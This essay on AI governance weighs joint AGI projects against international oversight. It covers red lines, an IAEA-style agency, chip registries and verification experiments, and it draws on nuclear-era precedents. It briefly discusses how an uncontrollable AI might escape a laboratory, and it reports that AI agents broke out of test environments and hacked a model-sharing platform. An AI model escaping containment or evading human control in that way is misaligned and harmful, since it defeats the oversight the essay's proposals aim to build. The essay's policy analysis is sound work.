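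Segerie thinks political will is scarce because few people in power have ever had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. A search of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI found "superintelligence" in 15, "takeover" in one and "cyber" in 518. In the US Congress, 40 members, or about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie runs an organisation that tries to persuade people in power of these risks, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

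These arguments support prioritizing enforcement over research more than they support choosing an inspectorate over a merger. An inspectorate would also need political will, both to be created and to act on what it finds. Segerie considers it entirely plausible that the EU will impose no meaningful penalties under its AI Act, even on companies that plainly break it, and points to weak enforcement of the EU's earlier law on social media. If enforcement is the main obstacle, it could hold back a new inspectorate too.

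### An exemption for the joint project

If governments did bring about the merger, they would ban everyone except the joint laboratory from training models above a compute threshold, as both MAGIC and *Taking control* propose. Critics object that this exemption defeats the purpose of the ban. States would cap compute because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and a joint laboratory would not know either. An AI that its makers cannot control might escape from an international laboratory, however well guarded, just as it might escape from OpenAI or the American military.

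Moving the threshold does not help. If states set it so low that a run just above it is certainly harmless, other countries will reasonably ask why they can't make such runs for their own important projects. If states set it so high that nobody can be certain a run above it is harmless, the joint laboratory can't be certain either. The critics also doubt that anyone could persuade the public to accept the exemption. People can accept that a technology is too dangerous for anybody to build, but they are less likely to accept that it is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group.

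Supporters of a monopoly can reply that the danger of a training run does depend on who is in charge, because competition makes it harder for a developer to stop. A company that halts a promising run may let a competitor take the lead, whereas a laboratory without competitors loses only time.

The reply is right about the motive to hurry, but being free to stop helps only if the laboratory notices the danger in time. The sudden gains in ability during training that worry Hausenloy and colleagues could also happen in a laboratory without rivals. And the monopoly lasts only while the ban on everyone else holds, so verification is still needed.

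MAGIC's own cautious plan also weakens the case for an exemption. While its researchers work on models of 2023 capability, the laboratory probably doesn't need one, since those models should fall below any threshold meant to stop AGI. It would need one only once it believed it had a proof of safety for something stronger. States could examine the proof and decide then, instead of granting an exemption when MAGIC is founded. Many people who want to prohibit superintelligence propose roughly this kind of condition. They would keep the prohibition, which would also apply to a joint project, until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it, which might take decades.

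The objection is weaker against MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill mostly assumes that the danger comes from haste and concentrated power, and on that assumption it is consistent to stop competing projects and let one shared project continue. But anyone who thinks no one can yet build superintelligence safely at any speed should still reject an exemption for the shared project.

That belief is in tension with the claim that research is not the bottleneck. Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence robustly, but argues that this calls for more political will, to secure the time that such a hard problem needs. The two positions are compatible if enforcement is the bottleneck now and research becomes the bottleneck once a ban is in force. A safety research centre would then deserve a higher priority than supporters of oversight first tend to give it, because its work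 takes years and should begin before the results are needed.

### Red lines first, an agency second

Those who want oversight first must also decide whether to start with the rules or with the body that checks them. The usual answer is to start with red lines, because they are easy to explain and governments and companies have already accepted the idea in some form. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has spoken of a red line that AI development must not cross. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the National Security Agency is to define a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities.

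These examples show that the parties understand the concept, which isn't obviously true of a merger, but they don't add up to half a treaty. Each company in Seoul agreed to choose its own thresholds. The American threshold will be classified, and the agency will share it with developers, so other states could hardly sign up to it.

The *Global Call* does not ask for an "IAEA for AI", although its drafters considered including one. They left it out mainly to win more support, because the phrase sounds technocratic to people outside the field, and not because they thought red lines could work without an inspectorate. Without an independent body to check compliance, each side has reason to suspect that its rival has already crossed a line.

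CeSIA has a two-track plan. On the technical track, it would bring together AI companies' safety teams to agree on common definitions of thresholds, then get these into the EU's code of practice and the guidelines of national AI safety institutes. On the diplomatic track, it would find a government willing to champion red lines and work towards a UN General Assembly resolution. CeSIA feared that the 2026 round of summits might be the last opportunity before AI outpaced efforts to govern it.

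The heads of the leading companies have also spoken in favour of oversight. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman joined Hassabis in calling for an institution modelled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement. Supporters count this as strong evidence that oversight is politically possible, but a chief executive risks very little by saying so. By Segerie's count, Amodei spent 13 seconds on risks when he had five minutes to address more than 20 heads of state in Delhi.

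### Did agreements come before institutions?

Supporters of red lines also argue from history that states usually agree on a rule first and leave the institution and the technical details until later. The historical record is mixed, but if they are right, it is not a serious objection that nobody has yet defined AI's red lines exactly or worked out how to inspect for them.

| Case | When states agreed on the rule | Who checks that they keep it |
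|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | The IAEA, founded in 1957 |
| Ozone layer | 1985, Vienna Convention (general duties); 1987, Montreal Protocol (binding cuts) | No inspectorate; states report their own figures, and a committee of members reviews them |
| Chemical weapons | 1993, Chemical Weapons Convention | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the convention created and which began work in 1997 |
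| Biological weapons | 1972, Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody |
| AI in the EU | December 2023, political agreement on the AI Act; in force August 2024 | The AI Office, which the Commission set up in January 2024, together with national authorities |

The ozone treaties fit the claim best. In Vienna, states accepted little more than a duty to cooperate. Two years later in Montreal, they agreed to cut production and use of specific chemicals, and they tightened the cuts several times as the science improved. This is a good precedent for starting with a loose commitment, but because the Montreal treaty has no inspectors, it is a poor guide to arranging inspections of data centres.

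The AI Act is a less exact precedent than its admirers suggest. Legislators passed it without defining every technical threshold, and expert groups are now working those out with the AI Office. But the Commission created the office before Parliament and the member states had formally adopted the Act, though after negotiators had settled its substance. More importantly, the EU already had an executive, a court and long experience of fining companies, while the United States and China share nothing comparable.

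The IAEA was founded eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its first decade, its inspectors checked only the particular facilities and materials that states had placed under safeguards. The treaty then required members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under the safeguards of an agency that already had some experience. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, observes that the safeguards system developed over time, although he doubts that the nuclear model suits AI.

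The claim is interesting only if it means that states accept a prohibition before they create the body that checks it, and the IAEA, which gave the proposal its name, is a counterexample. The IAEA's statute was itself an agreement between states, but every treaty organisation begins with an agreement, so if the statute counted, the claim could never be false.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about order when they negotiated over atomic weapons in 1946. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have handed atomic energy to an international authority, but the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. The two governments never agreed, and the arms race went ahead without either a ban or an authority. An agency with limited powers succeeded a decade later, partly because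 it required much less of both governments. This gives some support to building an inspectorate early, before anyone has settled the red lines, and giving it more to inspect as agreements allow.

Biological weapons show the risk of putting off the agency. The 1972 convention clearly banned them but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Efforts to control chemical weapons went better, under a treaty that included both a ban and inspections.

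Inspectors have limits too. Lawfare examines how the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that plans for an AI agency must allow for the same problems. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, yet OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks. Brundage similarly argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that even an agency with access to the biggest data centres would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

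In later comments, Segerie raises a different doubt, about relying entirely on a new international body. Segerie thinks a simple rule, such as a pause based on compute, would be far easier to enforce than one that requires an agency to judge whether each company is complying. Somebody would still have to measure the compute, but measuring the size of a training run is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe. The choice of red line therefore partly determines how capable the agency has to be.

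### What governments have asked for

In autumn 2026 many governments publicly asked for oversight of frontier AI, after incidents that had given them reason to. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in July a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When leaders met at the UN in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

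Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began the most specific appeal. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
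2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

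The third request cautiously proposes something close to an IAEA for AI. The signatories want states to explore creating an institution that would convene governments when a model crosses a threshold. They do not ask it to stop anyone, and they name no red lines.

Twenty-two people had signed the appeal at its launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 were leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stubb's office counted "22 leaders from 20 countries" in its Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, possibly because the appeal was still open to new signatures. The countries at the launch included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya,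 Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The signatories do not mention joint development, but this doesn't mean that they oppose it. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), issued in March, ministers committed to exploring joint work on frontier models with safety as a founding design principle. Canada and Finland made a similar commitment in April, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). The stated purpose was to strengthen their own AI capacity and depend less on others, so these plans resemble the catch-up laboratory much more than the merger. Three of the governments behind the September appeal were therefore exploring both joint development and international oversight,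 apparently without treating either as a condition for the other.

Two days after the appeal, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Segerie's summary in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, France wanted the world to govern frontier AI as it had governed nuclear technology after 1945, with independent evaluation of models, oversight and legal liability for companies. The comparison is ambiguous because the first plan after 1945 was for an international monopoly, but the measures France listed all fall under oversight.

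The United States and China took opposite positions at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reports that the two countries had nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

Two further texts came out of Paris in November. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments accept a common responsibility for building advanced AI that is safe, and add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is a much looser commitment than building a common laboratory. The other text, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, was for companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft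 and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA complained it lacked means of enforcement.

On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks. He argued that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology. As summarised in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), his appeal did not mention building AI together.

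The oversight-first case faces a similar dilemma because the United States is hostile to global governance. An agency that could inspect only the countries on the September list would miss most of the important developers. One that could inspect American and Chinese data centres would be much more useful, but at present it looks only somewhat more likely than a merger.

Supporters reasonably answer that partial oversight can grow into full oversight, while a European laboratory trying to catch up gets no closer to absorbing OpenAI by hiring more researchers. Common tests, shared incident reports and trained inspectors would all be useful to a later treaty that Washington and Beijing joined, and the deal on incidents between the two is a small start. But this depends on governments taking the later steps, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have gone half a century without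 agreeing on an inspectorate.

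## Proposals that build both together or in alternating steps

Governments could also found a joint project and an oversight body together, or take small steps towards each in turn. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote the most detailed plan of this kind in September 2024 and posted it in 2025. An early version, in the Future of Life Institute's July 2024 summary of a research grant to Belfield, had an AI agency and a "CERN for AI" as "two reinforcing institutions". The later plan has four institutions. Its joint project belongs to the United States and its allies, because Belfield thinks including China is neither feasible nor desirable.

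### Belfield's four institutions

| Institution | Phases, in order |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 1. Risk assessments before the largest training runs<br>2. Stricter security<br>3. Reports on chip use and audits of data centres<br>4. Official permission to release a model |
| International AI Agency | 1. National AI safety institutes test new models<br>2. The institutes pool data and methods<br>3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits<br>4. Monitoring of compliance begins<br>5. Trial inspections of data centres |
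| Secure Chips Agreement | 1. An identity number for each advanced chip, and a registry<br>2. Records of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits<br>3. Security features built into chips<br>4. No large chip sales to states outside the agency's safeguards |
| US-led allied partnership | 1. Agreement on a pilot project<br>2. The pilot<br>3. Larger investments, one chip generation at a time<br>4. Absorption of the remaining projects<br>5. Agreements with adversaries |

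The plan uses access to chips to secure compliance. A company gets large numbers of the newest chips only if it obeys its regulator, and a country gets them only if it accepts the agency's safeguards. Belfield expects this to work because a few allied countries make the chips, and because chips become outdated so quickly that a stockpile soon loses its value.

Domestic regulation comes first because the agency needs national rules to harmonise. A company planning a training run above a set amount of compute would notify its government, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. To catch undeclared runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random. A late reply may mean the chip is busy with an unreported run, and the auditor can check this without seeing what the chip is computing.

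Belfield's proposal built partly on a 2023 executive order that required American companies to report their largest training runs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the order was reversed in January 2025.

The agency would grow out of cooperation between national institutes. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for a danger and their governments adopt it, that method in effect becomes an international standard. Monitoring would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Inspections are a distant goal, and Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement.

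The chip agreement would build on existing export controls. Its first registry could rely on reports from only six companies. Later chips might be located by how quickly they respond to a signal, or might stop working without a renewed digital licence. The agreement would become a penalty for staying outside the agency only in the fourth phase.

Belfield would model the partnership on the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that developed the F-35, rather than on CERN. Allies would share the cost and receive limited access, and Washington would consult them but make the final decisions. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model, and decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger one. If all went well, chipmakers would sell their best products to the partnership first, or only to it, and private developers would join because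 they could no longer keep up. This would consolidate development without a formal ban. Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria, and ranks it first on five, second on security and last on feasibility.

### Rules first for allies, a project first for rivals

Belfield links the four institutions through conditions that in effect put them in an order, though without a common timetable. The order depends on who is joining.

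Allies might have to belong to the chip agreement to join the partnership. Once the agreement reached its fourth phase, its members would have to follow the agency's safeguards, which require domestic regulation. An ally would therefore regulate its own companies and accept outside checks before sharing in the project. This is close to an oversight-first order, though the pilot could start before the chip agreement was complete.

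China would go through the steps in a very different order, and to Beijing the plan would look like a project-first approach with an offer of talks at the end. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies alone. Export controls would stay in place while the partnership trained its first model, grew, and absorbed the Western companies. Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase, and even then China would not join the project, because Belfield regards the risk of espionage as unacceptable. Unlike the present controls, the chip agreement offers China a way to regain access to chips if it accepts verified safeguards. But China would probably have had no part in designing the body that judges its compliance.

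Belfield argues that the partnership would make those talks easier. A project with many members is harder to hide than a national one, since it has to tell them when a run will start and how much compute it will use. It could pass some of this to China, along with edited risk assessments. That is an advantage over a secret national project, but until there is an agreement, the partnership would decide what to disclose, and China could not check whether it had left something out.

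*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an imagined example of how badly a late agreement could begin. An American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will quickly improve itself, and threatens war unless development stops. This threat, which could have ended in nuclear war, is the only reason the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Nearly all the monitoring is of the United States, and China may receive older models or a share of the economic gains.

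*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China both join at the start. Each would use its own intelligence services for verification, and a shared technical body would pass everything it learned to both. Neither would have to trust the other's account or wait for a finished project. The drawback is that the two countries hardest to persuade would have to sign first.

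The harm from an interruption would depend on where Belfield's sequence stopped. If governments got no further than domestic regulation and shared testing, those measures would still be useful. If the agency started work but the chip agreement never reached its last phase, there would be little penalty for ignoring the agency's standards. A partnership that ended after its pilot would only have added another frontier developer. The worst place to stop would be just before the final phase, when the West would have merged its developers and China would have no verified assurance about what they were building.

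### Pooling compute before pooling developers

States could also share computing hardware while researchers stay in their own organisations. An international body would gather most of the advanced chips in a few guarded data centres, where national teams or companies would run their own projects under observation. Inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor, and OpenAI would not have to merge with its competitors.

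The fullest version of this idea, a scheme of multi-sovereign deterrence, partly combines joint development with oversight. The international body would initially develop safe models itself, then shift mainly to monitoring as states regained control of more of the compute. As under MAGIC, research above a falling compute threshold would be legal only at the supervised sites. The scheme is called "multi-sovereign" because member states, as well as the central body, would have the power to stop the machines. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a dangerous project remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centres, which members would build far from cities for that reason.

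Before any chips move, members need a reliable record of where the chips are, a treaty that lets the body direct them to approved sites, and off switches that work. Otherwise, the host country could seize the pooled chips and be stronger than before the scheme began, so pooling the chips and stopping there would be worse than never starting.

Supporters would begin with a small group of willing countries, possibly European, and add the great powers later. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which France proposed in May 1950 and which had working institutions by August 1952. This suggests that such a scheme could be set up quickly, but the Community's founders produced much of the coal and steel in question, whereas a small European group would start with few of the world's AI chips. To bring in the United States and China, supporters would rely partly on warnings that AI development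 outside the scheme could provoke escalating retaliation, up to the bombing of data centres. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because such a threat might start the war it is supposed to prevent.

### Joint work on verification

Rivals who can't agree on a project or a treaty might still develop the tools a treaty would need. The favourite precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty had not come into force, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. At a summit in December 1987 they decided to settle this with an experiment, according to an American announcement in the Reagan Library (1988). They reached a detailed agreement in May 1988, which is included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' collection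 *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended each test and measured its yield.

The United States already had a method for measuring nuclear explosions, called CORRTEX, that it wanted the Soviet Union to accept. The shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Reagan's *White House Statement on the Soviet-United States Joint Verification Experiment* expressed the hope that the tests would give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX. After the second test, the Americans declared the method effective and unintrusive in another statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The experiment was partly meant to persuade the Soviet Union, and it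 seems to have helped. The two governments signed new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. It and a companion treaty of 1976 were still in force when *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) described them.

Neither country had to stop testing first. In the same statement, Reagan insisted that the United States must continue nuclear tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. This is the most useful part of the precedent for AI, because it suggests that competitors can work on verification while they are still competing. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the scientists of 1988 knew what to measure from the limit set in a 1974 treaty, while governments have not agreed on a similar numerical limit for AI.

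*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that the United States run a verification project alongside a national AGI project but outside the AGI project's security perimeter. A Department of Energy laboratory could host it, and foreign partners could join because verification tools are less sensitive than powerful models. The paper cites an estimate that researchers could build convincing prototypes of rule-enforcing chips in about 18 months.

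That may understate the risk to secrecy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that designing verification hardware could require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips, and that some methods might reveal properties of a model that its developers had not noticed. But the paper also gives good reasons to cooperate. Each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped build, and the tool is more likely to work with its equipment.

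Two governments can start with only a claim to test, such as whether a data centre has carried out a training run above a certain size, and some hardware for the trial. Routine monitoring also requires legal powers and access to real data centres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends creating an incomplete verification system early, with enough authority that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly calls for many teams to build systems for checking particular claims, so that governments have several policies to choose from.

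If the work stopped halfway, the tools and the people who understood them would remain, so less would be lost than with the other designs. But governments could present the research as progress while AI development continued without limits.

Limited technical cooperation has some support on both sides. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, which reports the remark, still wants Washington to propose a working group in which the two countries would share how they use testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours exchanging methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. On the Chinese side, Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calls for scientists from both countries to work out independent checks that do not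 expose model weights. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and prefers narrow technical exchanges. These proposals are more modest than the 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists take measurements at their nuclear test sites.

### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes starting with existing companies. One or more of them would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. The host government, probably the American one, would set safety standards and could block a product or halt development. International agreements would come later, to whatever extent states could reach them.

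The share structure could link ownership to oversight. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might be available only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. A country could then gain influence over the builder by agreeing to rules, without waiting for a treaty conference.

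Foreign investors would also need confidence that the US government won't confiscate a company that becomes immensely powerful. Bostrom suggests laws and public pledges against nationalisation, data centres in several countries, and cryptographic keys. With the keys, the company's American data centres would run only while enough participating countries kept sending approval, so a large group of countries could shut them down but no single country could.

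Bostrom mainly argues that the model is practical, because the status quo in 2025 already roughly resembled it and it needs no new treaty organisation or huge public budget. It would also include more people than an American state project, which would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity, since many foreigners own shares or have pensions invested in them. Poor people would still have very little say, and the founders of today's companies might receive enormous fortunes for having taken risks with everyone else's lives.

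If the sequence stopped halfway, the result would look much like the present, with private companies racing under whatever rules their host government chose. The first half might also make the second harder. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises the model as one in which the government's framework both backs the companies' efforts and enforces safety rules. Bostrom wants influential shareholders in many countries because they would resist confiscation, but those shareholders would also have a reason to resist a long halt in training. He hopes that a share in the profits would make rival states less eager to race, but accepts that this is not currently enough to make them give up their own projects. In the preamble to a later version, Bostrom says that he does not have very high conviction in the model and mainly wants people to be able to compare it with others.

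### Scarce political effort

The main objection to building in parallel is that governments have limited attention for AI. The same officials would often have to negotiate both an inspectorate and a joint project, and a dispute over one can delay the other. Belfield's plan has eighteen phases and might take years or decades. Anyone who expects AGI soon may reasonably fear that governments would start all four institutions without finishing any of them.

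Belfield replies that each institution supplies something the others need. The agency can set safeguards, but it needs the chip agreement to penalise states that ignore them. The chip agreement needs the agency to determine who is complying. The partnership may want to send model weights to licensed organisations in member countries, and the agency could check that nobody copies the weights or retrains the model for dangerous uses, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear fuel. In return, the partnership could try out strict testing on a real frontier model, which would help the agency write its standards.

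These are good reasons to want all four institutions eventually, but they don't show that governments should build them at the same time. Belfield's own precedent suggests they don't have to, since the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty support each other even though states created them eleven years apart. The partnership also depends more on the agency than the agency does on the partnership. The agency could inspect private companies even if the partnership never existed, but without the agency, the partnership would have to verify its own conduct.

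However, the early steps don't all compete for the same effort. A chip registry mostly needs trade officials and a few companies, and the Joint Verification Experiment took only eight months from the summit to the first explosion. The partnership demands much more, because its largest data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which several parliaments would have to approve. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to postpone the partnership than to postpone registries, shared testing or research on verification.

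## Whether a joint project can control AI without verification already in place

Governments can start chip registries, shared testing and verification research before any joint project exists, but it is less clear whether a joint project can control AI without them. Supporters of starting with a project think general verification can wait because consolidating the most advanced development in one place provides most of the control by itself.

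### Why a monopoly needs a ban, and a ban needs checks

A joint project directly controls only what happens inside it. It makes the world safer only if developers elsewhere stop, or fall so far behind that they hardly matter. If a treaty requires them to stop, the project's members need a way to check whether they have.

Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island", a highly secure international laboratory outside which research on superintelligence would be illegal. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, argues that the rest of the world would have to work hard to detect and prevent unauthorised projects, which amounts to verification. How long the laboratory has for its research, whether 10, 30 or 50 years, would depend partly on how much governments were willing to spend on verification and enforcement.

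*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of breach to look for. A country might build a forbidden data centre, or it might carry out a forbidden training run in a known one. The warning has to come before the country gains a real advantage, and cheating has to be very likely to trigger it.

An unverified ban could leave the project's members worse off than an open race would. They would slow down because they believed they had no rivals, and an undetected rival could overtake them while they waited for a safety proof.

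Supporters of a joint project can reply that it would be too large for any rival to catch up with, or that its members would control the chips rivals need. If either were true, members could tolerate a ban that some developers evade.

### Outspending every rival

Nobody has tried to outspend every rival on the scale that MacAskill proposes, but American companies have tried something similar on a smaller scale for years. According to Bloomberg Intelligence findings reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance. Chinese companies use less compute and may give up some performance as a result. The performance gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June.

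The lead is easier to judge in units of time, because a cautious project would want to use that time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days models with freely downloadable weights took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is longer for cyber abilities, which are more relevant to a safety agreement. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best proprietary models did six to seven months earlier.

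The companies with the most chips seem to have a lead of three to seven months over the best Chinese open-weight models. This estimate leaves out unreleased systems, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. A merged project that spent several times as much would probably do better, but it would start with a small lead, and its rivals would keep improving.

A short lead may last longer than its length in days suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has done. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, and so slows down. A project that was 93 days ahead could therefore pause for more than 93 days before anyone caught up. This supports relying on a lead, but Gan also finds that growing compute works against it, because a secret effort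 needs less time to reach the frozen frontier as the pause goes on.

A joint project could use its lead safely only if it knew how long the lead was. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can see its rival's capability and choose its level of safety accordingly. Outsiders can currently learn much about Chinese capability because Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can test. A joint project that openly aimed to leave China behind would give Beijing a good reason to stop them from doing so. The project would then need intelligence about Chinese data centres to decide whether it could pause for three months without losing its lead. Gathering that intelligence would itself be a form of verification, done without China's cooperation.

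A lead also doesn't protect against a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability. If a model outside the project can help design a pathogen, it matters little that the project has had a better one for months.

### Controlling the chip supply

The second reply is more promising, since it would prevent rivals from training large models instead of trying to stay ahead of them. The United States and its allies have restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In 2024, Belfield judged that the controls had mostly succeeded in limiting what adversaries could buy or build. Smuggling seemed fairly limited, and a Chinese supply chain independent of foreign firms seemed years, if not decades, away.

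After four years of chip controls, the 2026 figures show Chinese models only a few months behind, which is disappointing if the controls were meant to keep them far behind. The controls may still have helped, since the gap might have been smaller or disappeared without them, but controlling the best chips has fallen well short of controlling the best models. Belfield had warned that restrictions would encourage smuggling, home-grown chips and methods that need less compute. The leaner Chinese approach that Bloomberg Intelligence describes seems to be an example of such methods.

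Belfield's whole plan depends on the assumption that AI progress will continue to come mainly from compute. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, if developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites, or if scaling laws (the regular relationships by which models improve with more compute and data) began to fail.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to deal with better algorithms by restricting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments might check such restrictions, argues that both are necessary. A ban on research is much harder to inspect than a ban on large data centres. The first paper suggests that monitoring would be made easier by the small number of people with the skills to contribute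 to frontier research, but that number is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is still a lot of people to monitor.

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, so his project would at first depend on a non-member to keep the chip supply closed.

Most importantly, enforcing chip controls already requires a good deal of verification, so the controls can't substitute for it. Members have to know who bought the chips, where they are now, and whether the buyer has resold them. Customs records, a registry and spot checks on customers all help them find out. Exporting countries can do many of these checks without the restricted country's permission. A more defensible version of the project-first order would therefore start the project together with a system for tracking chips, and leave inspections inside China or other non-member countries for later.

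### The same argument in 1946

In its dispute with the Soviet Union over atomic energy, the United States at first favoured inspection. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, proposed three stages. Countries would exchange basic science through a UN agency, then accept UN inspections while gradually sharing information about materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use only in the last stage. The State Department adopted a version in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

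In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards. The committee gave the problem to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. After seven weeks of work, they came to a different view. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

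The consultants began by studying inspection in detail and concluded unanimously that it could not work as the only safeguard. Peaceful atomic energy and bomb-making share many of the same steps. If countries could run their own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives several reasons why they would fail:

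- They would need to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and to understand each plant as well as the people running it.
- A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need about 300 inspectors.
- They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.
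- Few good scientists would want a job that consisted of policing and auditing.
- Each country would suspect the others of cheating, and the suspicion would itself be a reason to cheat.

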